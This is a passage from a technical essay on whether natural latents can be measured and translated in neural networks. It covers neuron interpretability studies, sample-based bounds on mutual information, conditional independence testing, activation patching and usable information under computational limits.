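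Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and stresses that the percentages depend on thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has a single function depends on how many of its weak activations one counts. That choice matters for natural latents because a neuron with its weak activations removed is a different random variable, with different mediation and redundancy errors.

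Some of the apparently unrelated things a neuron detects have a common history. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as ordinary generalisation. But someone who treats the three as separate concepts couldn't tell from the neuron's activation alone which one was present, unless each activated it to a different degree.

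In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In work published by Anthropic in November, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

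In the first example, a neuron in a version of the language model Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron represents "one concept" in the sense that it has a single, simple effect on the output. It is less useful as a latent about the world because it groups two unrelated things that share a name. The neuron could be perfectly readable without giving a person and the network a shared concept of anything outside the text.

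For facts, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model made an error, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If a fact is spread over many neurons, a set of neurons is a better candidate for the latent than any single neuron.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neuron activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made it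 fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

The result depends somewhat on which neurons one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may therefore have individual neurons that are easier to read but sets of active neurons that are much harder to summarise. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons, which is again an effect of how one groups the data. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

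Other findings conflict more directly with the case for neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. Different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different strengths, with little overlap, so the better variable might be a range of a neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of the network's information about a concept evidently lies outside the neurons that the researchers chose to represent it.

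Another candidate comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which found a privileged set of representations that a language model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam says a vision model represents a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, and expects different parts of a network to need different units. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the features a model uses in its computation needn't form a complete set of building blocks for its activations. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the main unsolved problem is deciding where one unit of computation ends and another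 begins, and that theories that take the units for granted skip this problem.

The evidence for neurons is strong enough to make them a sensible place to look for separate concepts. But it doesn't make them suitable as the observables in the theorems, because both agents must share those. A person doesn't observe a network's neurons, and another network has different ones. Cammarata's experiments with image networks show how much neurons can differ between networks even when all of them are easy to interpret. A small network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one trained on the same data has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

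Readable neurons don't solve the mediation problem either. A neuron that responded only to dogs would still leave the lighting and the pose unexplained. A set of neurons would help if together they accounted for nearly everything two parts of the input share, and if each neuron could be recovered from either part. The set would be the mediator that the first theorem needs, and its neurons would divide the summary into separate concepts. In the example with dogs and cats, three neurons would be enough if they encoded the animal, the lighting and the pose rather than one of the other 839 combinations.

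## Can the conditions be measured in a real network?

Suppose a researcher suspects that three neurons encode the animal, the lighting and the pose in a photograph. To apply the theorems, the researcher has to measure the errors in both redundancy and mediation. In the earlier example of Carol's coin, Wentworth and Lorell chose the probabilities themselves, so a short script could find the error by adding up about a million combinations of head counts. Nobody knows the probabilities of photographs, so the researcher has to work from a sample of photographs. A sample can often show that redundancy holds to within a small error, but it can hardly ever show the same for mediation without extra assumptions.

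### A decoder can certify redundancy

To test redundancy, the researcher trains a decoder, a model that sees only the left half of a photograph and gives a probability for each value of the latent. Its average loss is the number of bits it would take to record the latent's true values with a code based on those probabilities:

average loss = H(Λ|X1) + extra bits due to the decoder's mistakes

The loss exceeds the redundancy error by a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the loss is an upper bound on the error. The bound still holds when the decoder is poor, but it is looser.

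The researcher has to measure the loss on photographs that the decoder didn't see in training, and can use only a finite number of them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a margin for this. If the loss on one example never exceeds F, the average over N examples is within

F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. A decoder that never gives any value a probability below 1/1024 has F = 10 bits. With a million photographs, the margin at 99 per cent confidence is 0.016 bits. A measured loss of 0.05 bits would then show that the redundancy error is below 0.07 bits.

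The conditions are harder to measure for rare concepts. For the fox, the three errors together had to stay below about 0.0011 bits, and this formula requires about a billion photographs to reach a margin of 0.0005 bits. Sharper formulas, which use the fact that a good fox decoder rarely has a large loss, would require several hundred thousand.

A high loss proves much less, because the fault may lie with the decoder. The method can confirm redundancy but can't rule it out.

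### Why mediation is harder

The mediation error is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|Λ,X2)

Trained models give an upper bound on each term. But an upper bound on the difference requires a lower bound on the second term, which means proving that no model could predict the left half from the latent and the right half with a loss below that bound. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", and find it unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

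For example, suppose a camera adds artificial grain to a photograph, using a good cipher to generate the grain in both halves from one random 128-bit seed. The halves then share 128 bits of information unrelated to the scene. A latent that leaves out the seed has a mediation error of at least 128 bits, but no model anyone could train would detect the connection between the two patches of grain.

The practical option is to train both models anyway and subtract one loss from the other. McAllester and Stratos tested this for ordinary mutual information, without a latent. On artificial data where the two variables shared 153 bits, subtraction gave 150 bits, while the best of six alternative methods gave 89 and another gave 7. It also gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for pairs of English and German sentences.

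These estimates are plausible, but they aren't bounds. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled the pairs, the true value should have been about zero, but the method gave −2.4 bits for the articles and −2.6 for the sentences. An error of that size hardly matters for a total of 120 bits, but it is more than twice the information in any yes-or-no concept. An estimate this rough therefore couldn't show that a mediation error is small enough for the theorems.

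### How much can a sample prove?

A researcher might settle for showing that a latent fails to mediate, which takes only a lower bound on the error. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on lower bounds too. Take any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, for every possible distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time. If N is at least 50, then whatever the data, the number is at most

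2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96 per cent. This is in natural units, and for a million samples it comes to 47 bits.

A sample can't rule out a much simpler world. A million photographs, all different, could have come from a world with only 150 trillion possible photographs, because a million draws from that many would rarely include a repeat. In that world a photograph has at most 47 bits of entropy, so its halves can't share more than 47 bits of information. A method that reliably avoids overstating the shared information in every possible world therefore can't report more than 47 bits from such a sample.

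*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the same limit as a required number of samples, which grows exponentially with the mutual information to be certified. By McAllester and Stratos's formula, certifying 100 bits takes at least 90 trillion samples.

This limit matters little for showing that a latent fails, because a mediation error of a few bits already makes the two-variable bound useless for most concepts. It matters more for a claim such as "these neurons account for nine tenths of what the halves share", because calculating that fraction requires the total information the halves share.

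A second theorem is a bigger obstacle when the latent is continuous, as activations are. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether two variables are independent given a third, which is exactly the mediation condition. They assume that the variables have a joint probability density, and they require the test to wrongly reject independence at most, say, 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which it holds. They prove that any such test also rejects at most 5 per cent of the time when independence fails, however badly it fails, so it does no better than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 per cent of the time.

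Their proof encodes one observable in the fine digits of the latent. Suppose the latent is 0.3714 and a reading from the left half is 0.82. Adding the reading's digits to the end of the latent gives 0.3714000082. The latent now determines the left half, so once the latent is known, the left half gives no further information about the right half, and mediation holds. But the change is so small that the data look the same as before, so a test that rejects mediation for the original data will nearly always reject it for the altered data too, even though mediation holds there.

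Shah and Peters conclude that a researcher has to assume something about the data, and they offer a test with fairly mild assumptions. For one number from each half, such as the brightness of a pixel, it works as follows:

1. Predict the left number from the latent, and the right number from the latent.
2. For each photograph, multiply the two prediction errors together.
3. Check whether the average product is further from zero than chance would explain.

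If both predictions tend to be too high or too low together, something besides the latent variable connects the halves. The test is valid for large samples if the predictions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of samples n grows. Another version handles many pixels at once by using the largest result over all pairs.

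The test detects only links that make the errors rise and fall together on average. A stricter test, which looks for any dependence between the errors, can reject a latent that mediates perfectly. This happens when the latent sets the amount of noise in both halves, because both errors are then large in the same photographs.

### When the latent is discrete or the probabilities are known

Shah and Peters's result applies only when the latent is continuous. If the latent takes only a few values, a researcher can group the photographs by value and shuffle the right halves within each group. When mediation holds, the shuffled pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, so no classifier can tell them apart. If a classifier can tell them apart, mediation fails, and the classifier's loss gives a lower bound on the mediation error. With equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs, a loss of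 0.8 bits means the error, measured as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, is at least 0.2 bits.

This method works best for latents with few values, where it is least needed. A single feature such as "dog" almost certainly fails to mediate between the halves of a photograph. A set of neurons that had a chance of mediating would have far too many values. Even 20 yes-or-no neurons have about a million combinations, so a million photographs would leave an average of one in each group, which is too few to shuffle.

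Knowing the probabilities helps more. Shah and Peters note that mediation can be tested if the distribution of one observable given the latent is known. A language model gives an exact probability for any continuation of a text, which is not quite the same thing but is enough for an upper bound in one case.

Let X1 be a passage, X2 the passage that the model writes next, and Λ a set of activations computed from X1 alone. Since X1 determines Λ, the mediation error is

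I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|X1)

The second term is the model's own uncertainty about what it will write. A researcher can estimate it by averaging over many generated texts, without proving that no better predictor exists, because the model's probabilities are the correct ones for this distribution. An upper bound is enough for the first term, and a decoder that sees only Λ provides one.

If the model's uncertainty about its next 100 tokens is 250 bits and a decoder that sees only the chosen activations has a loss of 262 bits, the mediation error is at most 12 bits, up to sampling error. This bound is too loose for a single yes-or-no concept, which carries at most one bit. It applies to the network's own model of text, which is where the theorems require Bob's latent to mediate. It doesn't cover a latent that depends on both passages, and most image classifiers don't supply the probabilities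 needed to compute the bound.

### Activations computed without noise

Ordinary networks do something similar to hiding information in fine digits. This emerged in a dispute over the information bottleneck, a theory in which each layer of a network keeps the information relevant to the answer and discards other information about the input. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks first take in information about their inputs and later lose some of it. They suggested that this loss explains why networks work well on new data.

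Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment on a small network whose seven hidden layers narrow from 12 neurons to 2, with 4,096 possible inputs. Like Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, they sorted each activation into one of 30 intervals before measuring the information. With tanh neurons, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1, the information fell late in training as activations piled up in the end intervals. The information never fell with ReLU neurons, which have no upper limit.

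They argued that the rounding was responsible. Without noise or rounding, a continuous activation usually has infinite information about a continuous input, because each of its endless digits can carry some. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the true information is constant for a finite list of inputs. With 4,096 equally likely inputs and tanh neurons, it is 12 bits for almost any weights, trained or untrained.

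Treating a finite dataset as the whole distribution can make an arbitrary neuron qualify as a natural latent. Suppose a researcher does this with 4,096 photographs, splits each into two halves, and picks a random neuron in an untrained network. Every photograph gives the neuron a slightly different activation, so the activation identifies the photograph. Knowing the photograph fixes both halves, so they share no further information and mediation is perfect. Each half also occurs in only one photograph, so either half determines the activation and redundancy is perfect too. The neuron is then an exact natural latent, but it encodes only which photograph was chosen. Testing a decoder on new photographs avoids this mistake.

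Rounding makes the numbers finite, but the number of digits kept affects which condition fails. Suppose the two halves of an image agree on the first 10 binary digits of a brightness reading, the later digits are random and independent in each half, and an activation copies the left reading. Rounded down to 4 digits, the activation has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 6 bits. At 16 digits it has no mediation error, but its redundancy error for the right half is 6 bits. At exactly 10 digits it is a perfect natural latent. A real network has many activations, and a researcher has no given way to tell how many digits to keep for each one.

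A network's input-output behaviour doesn't determine how much information we measure in its activations. Doubling the activations of a ReLU layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves every output unchanged, but rounding the activations to intervals of fixed width then keeps about one more bit of each. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with a family of linear networks that compute the same function but contain different amounts of information about the input.

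Goldfeld and colleagues solve this by adding noise, a small random number with standard deviation β, to every hidden neuron's output during both training and use. The information is then finite and a property of the network itself. They agree that the earlier experiments couldn't have measured a true loss of information, but they found that the rounded measure does track how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class. Noise or rounding makes activations harder to tell apart when they are close together.

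Noise fits only the stochastic definition of a natural latent, because no observable can determine a random number that the network adds afterwards. The stochastic redundancy error is itself a mutual information, I(Λ;X2|X1), so one might expect it to be as hard to bound as mediation. Here the known noise helps in the same way as the language model's known probabilities. If a researcher adds the noise at the latent itself, and a decoder predicts the activation before noise from the left half with a root-mean-square error of s, then

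I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + s²/β²)

The table shows this bound for a hypothetical decoder with s = 0.05, next to the number of mistakes that Goldfeld and colleagues' networks made on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Noise β | Mistakes on MNIST | Redundancy error at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | no finite bound |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 0.04 |
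| 0.5 | 2,200 | 0.007 |

A little noise barely affects the network's performance, which makes this approach more convincing than rounding after the fact. But a researcher can make redundancy look better just by adding more noise, which also reduces the information the latent carries and so tends to worsen mediation. A claim that a feature is natural therefore needs to specify the noise level and the reason for choosing it.

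Estimating the information in a whole noisy layer also takes many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator has a guaranteed bound on its error, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they cite a proof that no good estimator of this kind can avoid this growth. In one experiment, guaranteeing an error within about 1.2 bits would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) lists other ways to get meaningful numbers, such as putting the noise in the weights or replacing mutual information with another measure. The natural latent theorems would need new proofs for a different measure, as they did for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

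### Finding a latent instead of checking one

If the researcher has no candidate latent to test, Wentworth and Lorell's resampling construction produces one from the observables alone, by the same redrawing as in the million-bit channel. For a photograph in three parts, it redraws each part from its probabilities given the original versions of the other two, then uses the three new parts together as the latent.

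Information shared by the parts survives resampling because the other two parts determine it, while detail private to one part changes. With at least three observables, if any latent has a mediation error of m and stochastic redundancy errors of at most r, then no error of the resampled latent exceeds 9m + 7r. Large errors in the resampled latent therefore show that no latent has small errors of both kinds.

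Wentworth and Lorell tried this on the 24 noisy instruments described earlier, where a single reading loses 2.139 bits of information about the hidden number. The resampled latent did about as well as the hidden number, with a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. Therefore, no latent for single instruments can have m and r both below 0.13 bits.

That test was easy because everything followed a bell curve, so a 24 by 24 table of covariances was enough to give all the probabilities. In general, a full probability table is needed, and it is far too large to be practical. *Natural Abstractions* quotes Wentworth's example of the patches of wood in a chair, where the table needs an entry for every combination of states, so its size grows exponentially with the number of patches. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states.

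A generative model that fills in missing parts of photographs could do the redrawing without a table. The result would depend on the model's quality, and the latent would be a scrambled photograph, which is difficult to read as a concept. The researcher would still have to measure its errors, which brings back the earlier problems.

An older version of the construction repeatedly redraws one variable at a time and looks for what never changes. As Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that survives this process, whereas statisticians want that information to disappear quickly.

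Neural networks can also search for shared information directly. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, estimate the size of the largest latent that each of two observables determines. They train one encoder for each of two images. Each encoder produces a "common" code and a "unique" code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct both images from them. The training penalises three things:

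- errors in the reconstructed images
- any difference between the two common codes, measured by KL divergence
- information in the codes, with a higher price for the unique codes than for the common ones

The higher price pushes shared information into the common code, and the second penalty keeps private information out of it.

Kleinman and colleagues tested the method on pairs of simple computer-drawn images with known shared properties. In one set, the two images differed in the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and in another, in the object's horizontal and vertical position. The method correctly separated the shared properties from the private ones in both sets. They also proved that it finds the right common code if the networks can express any function, though it may not separate the shared properties from one another.

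The size of the common code is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information, because training may not have found the best code. A lower bound is possible, but only with the kind of estimator that McAllester and Stratos's limit covers. The method also addresses only redundancy, so the mediation error would need to be measured separately.

### The other meaning of mediation

Interpretability researchers often measure mediation, but they use the word in a causal sense. Their usual tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one, copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the component carries much of the prompt's effect on the output.

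Neither causal nor statistical mediation implies the other. The layer that recorded only whether two independent bits matched is a perfect causal mediator, because it carries the whole effect of the input on the output, but it had a statistical mediation error of 1 bit. In the toy gas, a neuron might record the temperature exactly while no later layer uses it. That neuron would mediate statistically between the two chunks, but patching it would not change the output.

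Patching also has a problem of its own. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so information always has a way around any single component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the usual patching score mixes the component's own effect with an interaction, which measures how much that effect depends on the rest of the network. To separate them, they compare the usual score with the effect of the opposite patch, which restores the clean activation in a corrupted run:

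interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring

Two invented components show the difference. The first works only if the rest of the network is intact, while the second has a perfect backup. The last column shows a real attention head (a component that moves information between words) in GPT-2 small.

| | Needs the rest | Has a backup | Head L9H9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of corrupting it | 1 | 0 | 0.294 |
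| Effect of restoring it | 0 | 1 | 2.575 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −2.281 |

The figures for L9H9 come from 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the model must predict which of two people's names comes next. The head helps supply the right name. It has the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored, but ranks only twelfth by the usual score.

How much this matters depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used different names with none repeated, and to 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium. The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly to the change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs as benchmarks, so success on such benchmarks may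 not carry over to real models.

Groups of heads also interact. Earlier work had traced the naming task to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Corrupting those 26 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working and push towards the wrong name when they aren't. Scores for single heads don't show this interaction. An exact account would have to consider every subset of heads, and 26 heads alone have 67 million subsets.

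Choosing the neurons with the highest patching scores as Bob's latent can leave out facts that the network stores in more than one place. If two neurons hold the same fact, corrupting either one changes little, so both get low scores and a researcher may leave both out. Statistical mediation needs only one of them, but a set with neither doesn't account for that fact.

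## Does equal information give a translation that can be computed?

Suppose a researcher measures every error for a set of neurons and finds that all are zero. The first theorem then implies that the human concept is a function of those neurons. But a function here is only a rule that assigns one output to each input, and computing that output might take longer than the age of the universe.

### Identical information without a practical translation

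*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the problem with a one-way permutation, a reversible way of scrambling a string that is quick to do and infeasible to undo. If s is a random string of 1,000 bits and f is such a scrambling, then s and f(s) determine each other, so their mutual information is 1,000 bits, the most it could be. In practice, though, someone who has only f(s) can't work out s. (Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.)

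The example fits the natural latent theorems. If two observables each contain s along with some private detail, then Alice's latent s and Bob's latent f(s) are both natural latents with no error. Alice can easily compute Bob's latent from hers, but the second theorem guarantees a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, which is infeasible to compute.

Bob could also use as his latent a copy of X1 encrypted with a public key whose private key nobody has. The encrypted copy still determines X1, so it mediates exactly. But if the encryption scheme is good, nobody can feasibly learn anything about X1 from the encrypted copy, not even the answer to a yes-or-no question. If Bob may use any mediator, as the second theorem allows, Alice can't guarantee a feasible translation of any informative latent. A computable version of the theorem therefore has to restrict which mediators Bob can use.

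People who expect different minds to learn the same abstractions usually mean that the abstractions will be recognisably the same and fairly easy to translate. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that information theory alone could state this claim. They noted that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had framed a similar hypothesis in terms of both information and circuits, which are the computations inside a network. They thought most of Wentworth's results might carry over to a theory with computational limits, but that this could well take a lot of work and important changes.

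Wentworth said in 2023 that he totally agreed, and that encoding had been his main subject for the past month. But the 2025 theorems are still only about information. Wentworth and Lorell write that natural latents ensure translatability "in principle", and that the agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. For a network, someone has to work out which activations do so.

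### Information that a limited observer can use

One way to bring in computation is to measure only the information that a particular kind of observer can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of predictive models that the observer is allowed to use. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach:

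H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y|X)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this loss:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must also let the observer ignore X. If V contains every possible model, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information.

For example, let X be the two independent fair bits from earlier and let Y be whether they match, so that the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose the observer can only use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. No weighting of the two bits helps, so the best available prediction is 50 per cent and the usable information is zero. If someone computes the match and supplies it as a third input, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Computing something from X can never increase the ordinary mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues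 give a more practical example: an encrypted message becomes much more useful once someone has decrypted it.

Usable information is never negative and is zero when the variables are independent, but it isn't symmetric. For example, suppose f is a one-way permutation, s is a random 1,000-bit string, and the model family contains only fast models. Then s gives all 1,000 bits of usable information about f(s), while f(s) gives far less about s.

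This approach would make mediation easier to measure. With the family V fixed, a researcher no longer has to rule out better predictors outside it, and Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples approaches the true value at a rate that depends on the family's complexity. The researcher still has to find the best model in V, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. Mediation would also be easier to satisfy. For example, the secret seed behind the camera's artificial grain would no longer count as an error, since no feasible observer could use it.

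The drawback is that every result depends on the choice of observer. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of neural network. This worked against that type, but other types of network could still extract the attribute. A claim that some neurons mediate for one family of observers could fail in the same way for a slightly different family.

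Computational limits can also change which concepts look natural. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that a simple rule updates at each step. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an observer with unlimited computing power can simulate it exactly, while a limited one would learn about the moving objects that emerge. Suppose X1 is the grid now and X2 is the grid 100 steps later. X2 is a function of X1, so the whole of X2 is an exact natural latent. The theorems give no reason to single out the moving objects, even though those are what a limited observer would find useful.

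### Which steps of the proof survive?

The proof of the two-variable bound has five steps. The table shows what happens to each step if we replace ordinary uncertainty with the uncertainty of a limited observer.

| Step | For a limited observer |
|---|---|
| Divide the uncertainty about Λ′, given Λ, into what X1 would remove and what would remain | Holds by definition |
| Bound what would remain by r1 | Holds, because the observer can ignore Λ |
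| Replace what X1 gives about Λ′ with what X2 and Λ′ together give about X1 | Doubtful, because it reverses the direction of the information |
| Split what X2 and Λ′ give about X1 into two parts | Holds by definition |
| Bound the second part by r2 | Doubtful in general, because it reverses the direction again |

The last step is safe if a feasible calculation gives the exact value of Λ′ from X2, because Λ′ then adds nothing that the observer couldn't already work out. So the main problem is the reversal in the third step. In ordinary information theory it is harmless, because it makes no difference whether one describes X and then Y, or Y and then X:

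H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for observers limited to polynomial time, if one-way permutations exist. When X is a random string of n bits and Y is the result of applying such a permutation to X, describing Y and then X takes more bits than describing X and then Y. The difference grows faster than any multiple of log n. They also prove that no polynomial-time model that fits the easy direction of a one-way function can satisfy Bayes' theorem.

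Wentworth and Lorell's own proof method relies on similar reversals. One of their rules lets them redraw the diagram X1 → Λ → X2 as X1 ← Λ → X2. The two diagrams allow the same probability distributions, but converting the probabilities from one form to the other requires Bayes' theorem.

The difference between directions also appears in trained networks. Finzi and colleagues used rule 30, which updates a row of cells step by step and which researchers believe is hard to reverse. A transformer trained to predict the row eight steps ahead reached the lowest possible loss. When the task was to predict the original row from the later one, the loss stayed above its lowest possible value.

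### When the latent is useful for prediction

In the one-way example, Bob's latent contains everything that X1 and X2 share, but he can't use it to predict either of them because he would first have to recover s. Requiring that Bob's latent be usable for prediction restores much of the guarantee.

Suppose Bob has a fast procedure that takes Λ and generates a plausible X1, and that Alice's concept is a quick calculation on X1. We can then translate by generating an X1 from Bob's latent and applying Alice's calculation to it. Let x be the procedure's excess loss, meaning the extra bits it loses compared with the best possible prediction of X1 from Λ. Then

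chance that the translation is right ≥ 2^−(m + r2 + x)

where m and r2 are the ordinary mediation and redundancy errors. The argument is short:

1. The procedure's average loss on X1 is H(X1|Λ) + x. It is also the loss on the concept plus the loss on the rest of X1 once the concept is known.
2. The loss on the rest can't be below H(X1|Λ,Λ′), which is at least H(X1|Λ,X2) − r2.
3. Subtracting leaves a loss on the concept of at most m + r2 + x.
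4. If the average loss is L bits, the procedure gives the right answer an average probability of at least 2^−L.

With Carol's coin, someone who knows the bias can simulate 1,000 flips and take their median. Here m and x are zero and r2 is 0.058 bits, so the simulated median matches Carol's at least 96 per cent of the time, and the actual figure is about 98 per cent. In the one-way example, m and r2 are zero but x is very large, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

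This answers the encoding objection fairly well for a whole layer of a language model. Let the two observables be a passage and the model's continuation. The rest of the network generates the continuation from the layer's activations, so m and x are both zero within the model's own distribution. If a passage and its continuation each show what language the text is in, we can find the language by generating a continuation and reading it.

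This translation would disappoint an interpretability researcher because it doesn't identify any part of the layer as the concept. It also doesn't help with single features. If a feature leaves 20 bits of shared information unexplained, the guaranteed probability of a match is only about one in a million. An image classifier also has no built-in way to generate half a photograph from its activations, so x could be large.

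Wentworth once hoped for a more general result about format. He conjectured that, given the right abstraction, the low-level parts of a system would mostly follow distributions from the exponential family, a class that includes the bell curve and is fairly easy to calculate with. This might have made it easier to generate observables from a latent. *Natural Abstractions* reports that he later found his proof was wrong and thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the whole statement was wrong.

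### A theorem about next-token prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result that does concern representations. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) · p(y|c) · p(c)

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. The network has the same form as in the theorem of Nielsen and colleagues, with a last list of activations f(x) that gives each token's score through a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues assume that:

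- the network's predictions are exactly right
- there are enough tokens with sufficiently different weights to determine every dimension of f(x)
- the text so far and the next token together identify the concepts, except for a small probability ε
- switching between these tokens barely changes the probabilities of the concepts
- once the text so far is known, the same switch changes the log-probability of each relevant combination of concepts by at most a small amount δ.

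They conclude that, as ε and δ approach zero,

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c|x)] + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for each combination of concept values, and A and b are the same for every text. The formula holds because the network computes log-probabilities of tokens as weighted sums of f(x), while in the assumed model of text those probabilities depend on x only through p(c|x). Setting the two expressions equal for enough tokens determines f(x), much as in the earlier theorem.

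If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept, their activations then differ along a direction that belongs to that concept, and a linear classifier can tell them apart. The translation therefore requires only a weighted sum. The network can't store the latent in scrambled form here, because it must predict correctly and its last step is too simple to unscramble the latent.

This conclusion has two limits. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, the list has about a million entries, while f(x) has at most thousands of dimensions, so one generally can't recover the list from the activations. The formula also doesn't depend on how one divides the combinations into concepts. In the example with dogs and cats, replacing "dog" with "a dog in bright light or a cat in dim light" would only rename the same eight entries.

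The condition on δ needs care as well. By Bayes' theorem, the change in log-probability that it limits is

log [p(y1|c) / p(y0|c)] − log [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)]

Read literally, the formula in the paper requires this to be near zero for every combination c. The second term would then have to be nearly the same for every text, leaving the activations with almost nothing to represent. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying only to the combinations relevant to a given text, which would avoid this problem.

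Their concepts are also quite different from natural latents. Both satisfy mediation, which Liu and colleagues build into their model of text. But redundancy would require the next token alone to reveal the concepts, whereas their theorem requires tokens that reveal very little about them. This is more realistic for language, since a next token such as "the" gives almost no information about the topic. But because the concepts lack redundancy, the property that makes natural latents the smallest mediators, another set of concepts could explain the same text.

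Liu and colleagues ran simulations with known concepts. Adding observed variables made the concepts easier to identify, and linear classifiers became more accurate. For real models, they used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one yes-or-no concept. They computed the direction between the activations of each pair, trained a linear classifier for each concept, and compared every direction with every classifier. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier lined up much more with its own concept's direction than with the others.

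This agrees with the theorem but isn't a strong test of it. The classifiers were trained on the same pairs that defined the directions, so some alignment was almost inevitable, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

A further experiment suggests that finding the concepts without labels is harder. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on three Pythia models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. For each concept, they looked for the feature that best tracked the classifier's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds.

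### What can a mind learn from limited data?

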